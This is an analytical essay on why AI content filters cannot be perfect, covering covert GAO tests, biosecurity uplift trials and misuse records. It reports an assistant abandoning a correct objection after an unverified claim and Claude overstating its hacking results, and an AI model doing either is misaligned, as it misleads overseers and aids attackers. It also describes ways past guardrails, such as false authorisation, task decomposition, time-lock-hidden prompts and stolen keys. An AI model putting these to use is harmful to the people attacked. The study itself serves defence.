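*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can always tell from a text whether it is harmful. Suppose, for example, that the text is a program that runs a calculation and does damage if the calculation ever finishes. A filter that judged every such program correctly would also reveal whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. The paper relies on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what a program does.

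These proofs assume unlimited memory and texts of unlimited length, so Glukhov and colleagues concede that the result "does not technically apply" to real systems. They offer another argument that covers texts of limited length. If a text is forbidden, any coded version that the reader can decode should be forbidden too. But any permitted text could be the coded version of a forbidden one under some code. A filter that has no information about which codes the reader knows must therefore forbid everything or nothing.

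The logic is sound, but the standard is extremely demanding. Even a bus timetable would be suspect, because two people could have agreed on a code that gives it another meaning. In practice, the user has to get the model to use the code, and a filter that reads both the prompt and the answer may detect this. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover such filters, which Anthropic now uses.

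The closest thing to a published reply is a November 2026 preprint, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. Amer, Kinczel and Long call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a model that can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever do damage is not, because no algorithm can determine this for every program. Under an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts, so a guard that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted texts.

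If answers have a maximum length, however, there are only finitely many of them, and a complete list of correct verdicts would be an exact guard. Such a guard is logically possible, but nobody could write the list, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of just 100 tokens. Amer and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the earlier proof by Glukhov and colleagues, because the policy in their own work is a fixed set of texts, whereas the policy in the earlier proof depends on what the reader can decode.

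Amer and colleagues also show that exact control is sometimes possible after the text has left the model. If a monitor observes every action of a running program and can stop any of them, it can prevent the program from ever deleting a file without predicting what the program will do. This is useful for AI agents that act through software the company controls, but it can't stop a chatbot user from reading an answer and acting on it.

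### Harmful help from harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues' remaining argument is the most relevant to practice. Suppose a harmful project needs three pieces of help, and ordinary people have good reasons to ask for each. A filter could classify all three answers correctly and still fail to prevent the harm, which arises only when someone combines them, so making the filter better at classifying single answers wouldn't help.

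The attacker must know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a chatbot that supplies single letters doesn't help someone get a forbidden text, because he would already need to know the text to spell it. They think the risk has to be assessed case by case.

A monitor that examines all of an attacker's requests together can stop him if the company can tell which requests are his. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who uses accounts that the company can't connect. Say that three accounts request A, B and C. They may belong to three strangers or to one person who combines the answers elsewhere. The company's records look the same either way, so no analysis of them can settle which it is. The model's internal activity doesn't help, because it depends only on the same requests.

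The company may still have a useful defence if honest users mostly keep long-standing accounts while attackers use new ones, because it can then treat new accounts with more suspicion. But if honest users with the same needs also use new accounts, the company can't block more attackers without blocking more of these users. If attackers can retry and learn from what the service blocks, their chance of success approaches certainty as the number of attempts grows, at any fixed low rate of wrongful blocks, even when honest users mostly keep long-standing accounts.

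Sun and colleagues tested this on 91 tasks whose results software could check, along with 11,393 legitimate requests for the same kinds of help. Each defence was allowed to block at most 1% of the legitimate requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten defences either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. An attacker who adapted based only on which requests the service allowed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never changed approach.

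The researchers included only tasks that the service refused when asked directly but whose parts it all allowed, and that a weaker model on the attacker's side could divide, so these figures don't apply to harmful projects in general. The last condition suggests that knowing how the pieces fit together is becoming less of an obstacle, at least for tasks like these. The result also depends on the company being unable to link the accounts. Reliable identity checks or a cost for each new account would make the attack harder, but they would also reduce privacy and keep out some honest users.

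### A filter with less computing power than its model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) assume that companies want filters to be much cheaper to run than the models they protect. This is realistic because a company that had a filter as capable as the model, and trusted it, could use the filter as the chatbot.

Their main proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computing. The standard design, from 1996, starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step:

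answer = r^(2^t) mod n

The number n is the product of two large primes, which the puzzle's maker knows and can use to take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the t squarings one after another, and that extra computers don't speed this up. If t is 100 million, a filter with time for a million steps can't solve the puzzle, but a model with time for a billion can.

Ball and colleagues lock a harmful request inside such a puzzle, which makes the request look like random noise. Ordinary writing contains plenty of harmless randomness, such as the choice between two equally good words, and the proof shows how to hide the noise in such choices. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the finished prompt from an innocent one, so if it accepts innocent prompts, it must also accept some harmful ones.

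The theorem shows only that some models exist that no fast prompt filter can protect, and Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. It checks its prompts for hidden puzzles, solves any it finds and follows the instructions inside. There is no reason to expect an ordinary chatbot to do this. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore claims more in its headline than the theorem proves.

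Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that looked contrived have led to real attacks before. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. Quanta Magazine also reports that in October 2025 researchers inspired by the theorem got forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots by exploiting the difference in power between filter and model. The chatbot attack is better evidence about real products than the theorem is, but a company can respond to a particular attack with a stronger filter.

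A further theorem applies even to output filters with more computing power than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the proof and makes it easier to see that the construction changes the measure of harm along with the model, so that answers to innocent prompts now count as harmful. The theorem therefore shows that some conceivable kind of harm would escape every efficient filter, but it doesn't rule out filters that can recognise a recipe for a nerve agent. Ball and colleagues themselves say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with subtler cases, such as a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

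### Checks on the model's internal state

The main theorem applies to filters that work from outside the model. It may not cover a check on the model's internal activity, like the one in Anthropic's newest design. If the model has already worked out what a disguised request means, the check may be able to detect that meaning without having to decode the request itself. Glukhov and colleagues also left such checks out of their proofs, although they doubted that anyone could guarantee their reliability.

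So far nobody seems to have provided that guarantee. *BarrierSteer* (2026) presents a method for steering a model's internal state away from harmful answers, but states that the method has no worst-case guarantee. Developers can train such a method on only a finite number of examples, far fewer than the number of possible internal states. A state that looks safe can also lead to harmful text, because the model processes it further. The paper still describes the method as useful in practice, partly because similar checks already work in commercial systems.

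*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports a mathematical search for gaps in toxic-language filters built on three language models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. The search covered each filter's internal representation of text rather than the text itself, which made it feasible to examine whole regions at once. Every filter had provable "safety holes", regions where it would pass content that it should block. A hole is dangerous only if an attacker can write a text whose representation falls inside it. Still, the result shows that mathematical methods can be used to find faults in a particular filter as well as to prove limits on all filters.

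### Worst cases and ordinary attackers

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, which announced a proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable.

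The proof doesn't support everything claimed in the announcement. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers harmful prompts for which the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n" is true but unprovable. That statement is about the prompt's complexity, and a filter doesn't have to prove it to block the prompt. A filter that blocks everything is useless, but it is finite and nobody can get past it. Any sound version of the claim must therefore also require the filter to let harmless prompts through, as Amer and colleagues' does. Vassilev also extends his theorem to systems that limit the length of a prompt. If he means that no perfect filter could exist even in principle, this is hard to reconcile with the observation that a finite set of texts always has a complete list of correct verdicts. He is more convincing on the practical point that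 no organisation has the resources to test every prompt that fits into a modern chatbot.

Even the sound proofs concern the worst case, so we can infer little from them about how often a filter will fail. Amer and colleagues show that, for any pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks as small a share of the permitted answers as you like. It passes a finite list of permitted texts that covers nearly all the traffic and blocks everything else. No general method can produce such lists for an undecidable policy, but because they exist, undecidability alone doesn't force a high error rate.

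A low average error rate may not be much comfort when attackers choose the prompts. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound:

expected loss per use ≥ share of uses by attackers × their chance of success × loss from a success

If one use in a million comes from an attacker, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs a billion dollars, the expected loss is at least $100 per use, however well the filter handles other users. These numbers are invented. A company can reduce the attackers' chance of success, and none of the proofs sets a general minimum for it.

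These arguments also don't establish how much work an attack on an ordinary chatbot takes. Wolf and colleagues' formula gives the length of a prompt that would work, here five sentences, but doesn't estimate how long someone would need to find it. That search could take ten minutes or several months, so AISI's timings of expert attacks remain informative. A company can't honestly promise that a filter for a general-purpose chatbot will stop every harmful request and allow every harmless one, but it can make harmful requests hard to get through. NIST sets much the same goal of making new attacks take more resources to find than attackers have.

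## Covert tests of public chatbots and trials of real-world advantage

Most people who have tested the strongest guardrails break software professionally or for prize money. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, tried something closer to what an ordinary criminal might do. Its investigators posed as members of the public and, without telling the companies, asked four consumer chatbots to help plan attacks. All four eventually gave usable help.

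The test shows that the guardrails failed, but not how much the failure would help an attacker, because nobody tried to make the same plans without a chatbot. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than with their other sources. Other researchers have measured uplift in controlled trials, mostly in biology, and their results range from a fourfold gain on written problems to no clear gain in laboratory work.

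### The GAO's four tests

The GAO's report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814), is dated 16 October 2026 and was released on 18 November. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, requested it.

According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) used surveys and web traffic data to choose four widely used American chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Homeland Security News Wire lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The GAO report labels them platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which company's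 chatbot produced which plan.

Every chatbot refused some requests at first, but the investigators got around the refusals and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours of testing. The GAO added that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so the 12-hour figure, unlike AISI's timings, does not measure safeguard strength.

The investigators then checked the plans through research, site visits and conversations with experts, and judged them "largely viable". The plans contained mistakes. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) mentions misplaced roads in one case and high walls that would have blocked the view in another. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds a proposed date on which no event was scheduled.

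Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's technology audits, called the two bomb plans "free of hallucinations" in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. He also said that a bomb squad commander had confirmed that one device would detonate. The first remark is hard to reconcile with the mistaken date if, as Homeland Security News Wire reports, the bomb plans were the ones that named exact dates. Both remarks go further than the GAO's own assessment, which covered whether the information could assist planning, not whether an attack would succeed. For safety, the GAO also changed some of its checks and left some instructions untested.

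Neither scenario involved biological weapons, where companies have concentrated their strongest guardrails. Cisco's researchers reportedly got past those guardrails too, but the GAO's result doesn't show how easily its investigators could have done so.

### The companies' objections and the GAO's answers

Anthropic complained that the GAO had no baseline for what the investigators could have done without a model. The GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. This is a fair answer as far as the guardrails are concerned, because showing that a chatbot gave out information it was supposed to withhold doesn't require a baseline.

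In the passage that CBS News quotes, the GAO concedes that the details "were not novel" and that many are on the internet, but says that plans which "could have taken weeks or months" took hours with AI. The GAO says it did not measure speed, so this estimate is the investigators' judgement, not a finding of the test. It may be about right, since experienced investigators have some idea how long such work takes.

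Anthropic also objected that four tests are too few for statistics and that chatbots given different scenarios can't be compared. The GAO agreed on both points. One test of each chatbot can prove that its guardrails can fail, but it is very little evidence of how often they do. The four successes together are slightly stronger evidence. If attempts like these succeed with probability p, all four succeed with probability p⁴, which is 5% when p is about 47%, so the result would be surprising if the true success rate were well below half. This calculation assumes that the attempts were independent, but one office ran all four and could apply what it learned from one to the next.

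All four companies said that their products had improved since the tests. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reproduces a statement in which an OpenAI spokesperson stressed that the GAO had used an older version of ChatGPT months earlier.

OpenAI offered some evidence for the improvement by sending GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 of the responses. OpenAI said the newer model generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. FedScoop reports that OpenAI had found that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts behind them. IBTimes UK points out that the GAO's report contains no independent check of this test.

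Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the replay is weak evidence about whether a new team with 12 hours would fail. A replay is a fixed test, and the investigators would presumably have looked for ways around Astra's refusals too.

The three responses, out of 325, amount to less than 1%. Walsh said that one company, presumably OpenAI, had sorted more than 300 of the GAO's prompts and found that about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected towards something less harmful. He thought this almost showed off the company's safeguards, but added that the investigators still "got the nefarious information" they were after.

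Two things could explain how such a small failure rate still led to a plan. The three responses may have supplied most of what the investigators needed. Or much of the useful material may have come from answers that OpenAI considers acceptable, in which case a model that refuses those three prompts would barely hinder the next attempt. The second case would be a practical example of the problem Glukhov and colleagues described in theory. Only a record of what each response contributed could show which explanation is right.

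OpenAI complained about the lack of such a record, saying that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from information supplied by the investigators, outside research and the GAO's own analysis. The GAO pointed to further detail in its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had eventually provided information usable in an attack. OpenAI's objection has some force, since MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience. A professional investigator may be able to make a workable plan from fragments that wouldn't be enough for a novice.

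Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It responded that it layers its protections because it assumes that an attacker can defeat "any single protection". That is sensible, but the GAO tested the services as customers use them, with whatever layers each company had in place, and got through all of them. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories after the investigators had read the answers, and the auditors couldn't tell whether these removals were safety measures or errors.

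SpaceXAI said that it moderates Grok accounts differently by type, and that it considers paid American accounts, which the GAO used, lower risk than free or foreign ones. The GAO may therefore have encountered weaker moderation than a free user would. But the price of a subscription is unlikely to deter somebody planning an attack.

Outsiders can't easily resolve these disputes, because the GAO withheld its prompts and methods so that nobody could copy them. Walsh said the office had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish at all. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked for enough additional detail to reproduce the results and possibly strengthen its safeguards.

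### How researchers measure uplift

Suppose that an attacker has a chance p₀ of succeeding with search engines and books, and a chance p₁ if a chatbot also helps him fully. Suppose too that he gets past the guardrails with probability f, and otherwise carries on with the search engines. The chatbot then increases his chance of success by

f × (p₁ − p₀)

The GAO's test concerns f, while Anthropic's complaint about the baseline concerns the uplift, which is the difference in brackets. If a chatbot only repeats what the attacker would have found anyway, the uplift is close to zero, and even a complete failure of the guardrails adds little danger. If the uplift is large, even a small f can be too high.

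Researchers estimate the difference by randomly dividing similar people into two groups, giving both the same task, and letting only one group use the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may be more skilled or determined than those who don't.

Trials may report the result as a difference or as a ratio, which can leave very different impressions. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 4% is a fourfold improvement but adds only three successes per hundred attempts, while a rise from 50% to 70% is only a 1.4-fold improvement but adds twenty.

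The answer also depends on who the participants are. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that a person working alone mostly gains information and help with troubleshooting, and remains limited by manual skill. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to get more out of the same information. States may gain relatively less because they are already capable, but a modest improvement to a well-equipped programme could matter more than a large improvement to an amateur's work. Most published trials have tested novices, so they provide little evidence about organised groups or states.

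### Novices at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Of the participants, 77 chosen at random could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 could use the internet but no language models.

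The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. They had to pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The trial measured what novices can do with models running without safety classifiers, a part of the question the GAO left open. It therefore does not test content filters.

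The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks in sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). With so few successes, the gap could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to models could plausibly have cut a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by about two and a half.

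Hong and colleagues planned the trial around expected completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to biosecurity officials.

There are some hints of a benefit in the individual tasks. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, which just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with language models also finished about six days sooner. The researchers afterwards fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this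 kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That leaves roughly a one in seven chance that access doesn't help at all. This analysis is weaker evidence because it wasn't planned in advance, but it fits the other results. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with language models than of the other group reached the step.

Records of how people used the models help in judging the GAO's remark about weeks shrinking to hours. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they asked for the correct materials about as often. On the DNA task, the models frequently supplied wrong sequences and reagents, and a novice has no good way of noticing such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people in the model group became less convinced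 that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. A model can save a person a great deal of planning time without making them able to complete the lab work.

The trial may understate the uplift a serious attacker would get. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work. More practised users might have got more help, although the people who used the models most did no better on the cell task than those who used them least. In other ways the work was easier than real misuse, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some steps, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

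The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The best ones available during the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in its last weeks, and their makers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues say their result isn't suitable as an estimate of the worst case. One of the two funders they name, the Frontier Model Forum, was set up by AI companies. It advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the team registered its main measure before the participants started work.

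### Written problems and attack plans

Novices gain much more from models when the task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without access to models on eight sets of biological problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that many users did not use them as effectively as they could have. The same may be true of some of the laboratory participants.

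Zhang is also one of the few to report on both guardrails and uplift. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible harmful uses. This figure is self-reported. Such information is also used in ordinary research, so companies may have allowed much of it on purpose.

A fourfold gain in the accuracy of on-screen answers is consistent with a 1.4-fold gain in finished laboratory work, which takes manual skill and many correct steps in a row. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing uplift figures from such different study designs, and recommends that researchers measure separately how people find information, plan, troubleshoot, carry out the physical work and recover from mistakes.

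A trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights is the closest equivalent to the GAO's test that includes the baseline the GAO lacked. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 people with little or no relevant education to write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only the internet, and another had help from an unreleased model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This design let the researchers measure separately whether the model helped people write a plan from nothing and whether it helped them improve an existing one.

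Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that uplift would count as "material" only if a score was significantly higher with the model, after correction for multiple comparisons, and higher by at least a tenth of the whole scale. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. The experts also judged separately whether the instructions in plans made with the model reached the standard of an experienced teacher with a doctorate.

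| Type of weapon | Plans made with the model whose instructions experts rated as expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological rows show why a baseline matters. The model gave expert-level instruction about equally often in both areas, but its users' plans clearly beat those others made with a search engine in only one. An evaluator who looked only at the model's output, as the GAO's investigators mostly did, would have had no reason to distinguish between the two.

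A finding of "no material uplift" also does not rule out a smaller benefit. An improvement of 8% of the scale would not count as material, however certain it was, and new and revised plans both had to improve. On chemical weapons, for example, the model did help people revise the non-scientific parts of their plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' predictions, much like the GAO's verdict of "largely viable".

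After the trial, Amazon trained the model further on examples of the radiological problem and updated its content filter. The researchers say a repeat test found no result above the thresholds. Ideally, a developer would use such a trial this way, but Amazon was judging its own product, and the paper gives few details of the repeat test.

Baselines in these trials can change as well. In November 2026, the developer Reflection described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection compared an early version of its Beam model with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that people already had, rather than with a search engine. Reflection states that the results are not statistically significant and that the trial covered a single pathogen and involved no laboratory work.

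Comparing a new model with an existing one is a sensible way for a company to judge whether a release would add to the danger, but it can also make a growing danger look small. In a hypothetical case, a novice has a 10% chance of writing a sound plan with a search engine, 20% with the best open-weight model and 22% with a new model. The new model's uplift is two percentage points by Reflection's method and twelve by Amazon's. If every developer measured against the previous release, each could accurately report a small increase while the total kept rising.

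### Why nobody can yet multiply the two results

Multiplying the GAO's f by the uplift from a trial would be misleading, because the two figures come from different people, tasks and models. The GAO's professional investigators planned attacks with explosives and attacks on the grid, using the consumer chatbots of spring 2026. The laboratory novices worked on a virus, using models from the middle of 2025 that had no filters. A high f for one task and a modest uplift for another are very little evidence about the danger of either.

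Researchers could in principle randomly assign novices to do the same task with the internet alone, with a current model as released to the public, or with the same model without its guardrails. The difference between the first and third groups would show how much the model can help novices without guardrails, and the difference between the first and second would show how much of that help remains with them. Parts of this design already exist, since Zhang's participants used models with safeguards in place and Amazon tested its model before and after the repairs. But neither published a comparison of the same current model with and without its guardrails.

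Such a trial would also be slow if it involved laboratory work. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. The GAO ran its tests in spring 2026 and released the results in November, when all four companies could say their products had changed. *Beam Model Technical Report* states that Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but gives no results.

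## Records of misuse and failure in deployed systems

Nobody in the GAO's test or the laboratory trials meant any harm, so researchers rely on records of real use to learn what happens when people do. AI companies publish threat reports about accounts they banned, security firms find prompt logs that criminals left exposed, lawyers put chat histories into court filings, and incident databases collect cases from the press.

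These records show that criminals and spies have gotten a great deal of help from guarded models, often just by falsely claiming to have permission. They also include refusals that held and cases where guardrails blocked honest people at a bad moment. But we can't use them to estimate how often guardrails fail, because they include only the cases somebody noticed.

### What the records leave out

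Suppose that N people misuse a model in a year and that the company notices each of them with probability d. On average,

cases found = N × d

and outsiders see only the product. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its own investigators had picked them out. We would expect that total from 1,040 offenders if the company caught 80% of them, and also from 83,200 offenders if it caught 1%. A rise in bans from one year to the next could likewise mean more misuse or better detection. And since people who gave up after a refusal may not appear at all, even a complete count of offenders wouldn't give the share of attempts that guardrails stopped.

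Companies then choose which cases to describe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company cautions that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. When OpenAI described a Russian and an Iranian influence operation in October 2026, it did not disclose how many accounts the operations had used, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Court filings are also selective, because people sue over the worst outcomes and each side quotes the messages that help its case. Still, unlike a benchmark score, a record can prove that a particular failure happened and show in detail how it happened.

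### What attackers typed

Programming assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save a log of the user's prompts on the machine where they run. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published an analysis of logs from attackers' machines. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains that the attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake. The AI companies did not select these logs, so the logs may include misuse that the companies never noticed.

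Talos calls the collection significant but doesn't say how many logs, attackers or requests it includes. It describes about ten operations, chosen to show the range of what it found, so its conclusion that most attackers got what they wanted is an informed impression rather than a measured rate. Some of the records are extensive, with 64 sessions in one operator's files and more than 4,200 actions by the AI across two long sessions in another case. The sample probably leaves out careful criminals. It probably also leaves out people who gave up at the first refusal, because they would have left few records.

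Talos found that the attacker usually just claimed to be allowed to do the work, for example because he owned the equipment or was taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty (a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws). It found no elaborate disguises. Google's threat researchers had described a similar case in November 2025, in which Gemini refused a request and then helped once the user claimed to be in a hacking competition.

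Other attackers split the work into innocent-looking pieces, a problem Glukhov and colleagues had described in theory. In an operation called Hephaestus, more than a dozen AI agents each handled one narrow part, and none had the whole plan. The operators broke into several organisations, mostly in South-East Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a guardrail had been triggered.

AISI's experts needed hours to find a universal jailbreak for the strongest guardrails, but most of these attackers didn't need one. They asked for things that security professionals also ask for and that companies deliberately allow, and their requests were wrong only because they were lying.

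In one exchange, a single unverified claim was enough to make an AI assistant drop a correct objection. A man who ran a bulk-mail operation asked the assistant whether he could legally write to millions of people about an "account update". The assistant objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan close to phishing. When he replied that his site had once had about 50 million members, it withdrew the objection entirely and even offered an innocent explanation for file names suggesting that the addresses came from other companies. His own records would have contradicted him, because he had described those lists elsewhere as other companies' customers.

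Some refusals held. Models refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and to build a fake personnel form for stealing passwords. But in other conversations, a user who said he owned the site got help with password attacks. Another attacker, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model resisted him firmly, but only after writing the basic tool.

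Several of the cases provide no evidence about guardrails. Axios illustrates the findings with a French-speaking hacker who scanned 9,180 internet hosts and collected data from 54 systems. Talos recovered no conversation between this person and the AI, so nobody can tell whether the model refused any requests. In a case of illicit cryptocurrency mining, the recovered conversations don't connect the AI to the mining tools. One user appeared to be a legitimate bug hunter working within a company's written rules, so the model's full compliance was appropriate.

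Attackers' results depended a good deal on their skill. Novices built crude tools that they couldn't repair or extend, while experienced attackers built systems that ran whole intrusions unattended. This fits the trials of AI assistance in biology, where novices improved much more on written tasks than in laboratory work.

Nick Biasini, a technical leader at Talos, told Axios that he had hoped for more protection but that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. He advised companies to build their own protections and said, "Don't trust model guardrails." Cisco sells such protections, and the logs contain no test of them.

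### Espionage and the limits of account monitoring

The most discussed case from a provider's own records is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and labelled GTG-1002. According to the company, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The attackers told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm and split the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

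Despite its safety training, Claude did not detect that the campaign was malicious, and a filter that checked one request at a time would have found little to block. Account monitoring was more effective, and the group's sustained activity led to its detection in mid-September 2025. Over about ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts and warned the affected organisations. The attackers had already got into some systems by then, so monitoring shortened the campaign but did not prevent it.

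Outside researchers questioned how much of this they could check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders search their networks for the same attacker. Others doubted the 80 to 90% figure, partly because Anthropic said that Claude had overstated its results and claimed to have login details that didn't work. Some suspected the report was marketing, since a story about Claude's hacking skill also advertises Claude. These are good objections to the claims about how autonomous and how new the campaign was, but they cast less doubt on the account of the guardrails failing, because Anthropic had little to gain by inventing that.

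In its September 2026 report, Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several groups. It also wrote that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that freely available software now reproduces much of what the group did. For example, a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it until they no longer did. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in the report, but many victims had already lost data.

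Stolen access makes monitoring even harder. Companies that build on a model connect to it with an API key, a secret code that the provider uses to identify and bill them. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a key from one victim and used it to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. A French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so that his traffic blended in with the owners'. Talos found signs of the same practice. If the provider bans the account behind a stolen key, it cuts off the legitimate customer, and the attacker switches to another key.

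Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Claude Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against hacking than the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that the attackers used. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable came out only in June 2026, near the end of the period, and the finding of no cases, like the count of 832, depends on detection. According to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, Anthropic also blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and has since tightened its restrictions on such work.

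### What refusals achieved

Evidence that refusals stopped somebody is harder to find, because a person who gives up leaves no attack to investigate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company's models consistently refused plainly malicious requests and gave attackers no new capabilities. But such requests are easy to refuse, and the attackers Talos described mostly avoided them.

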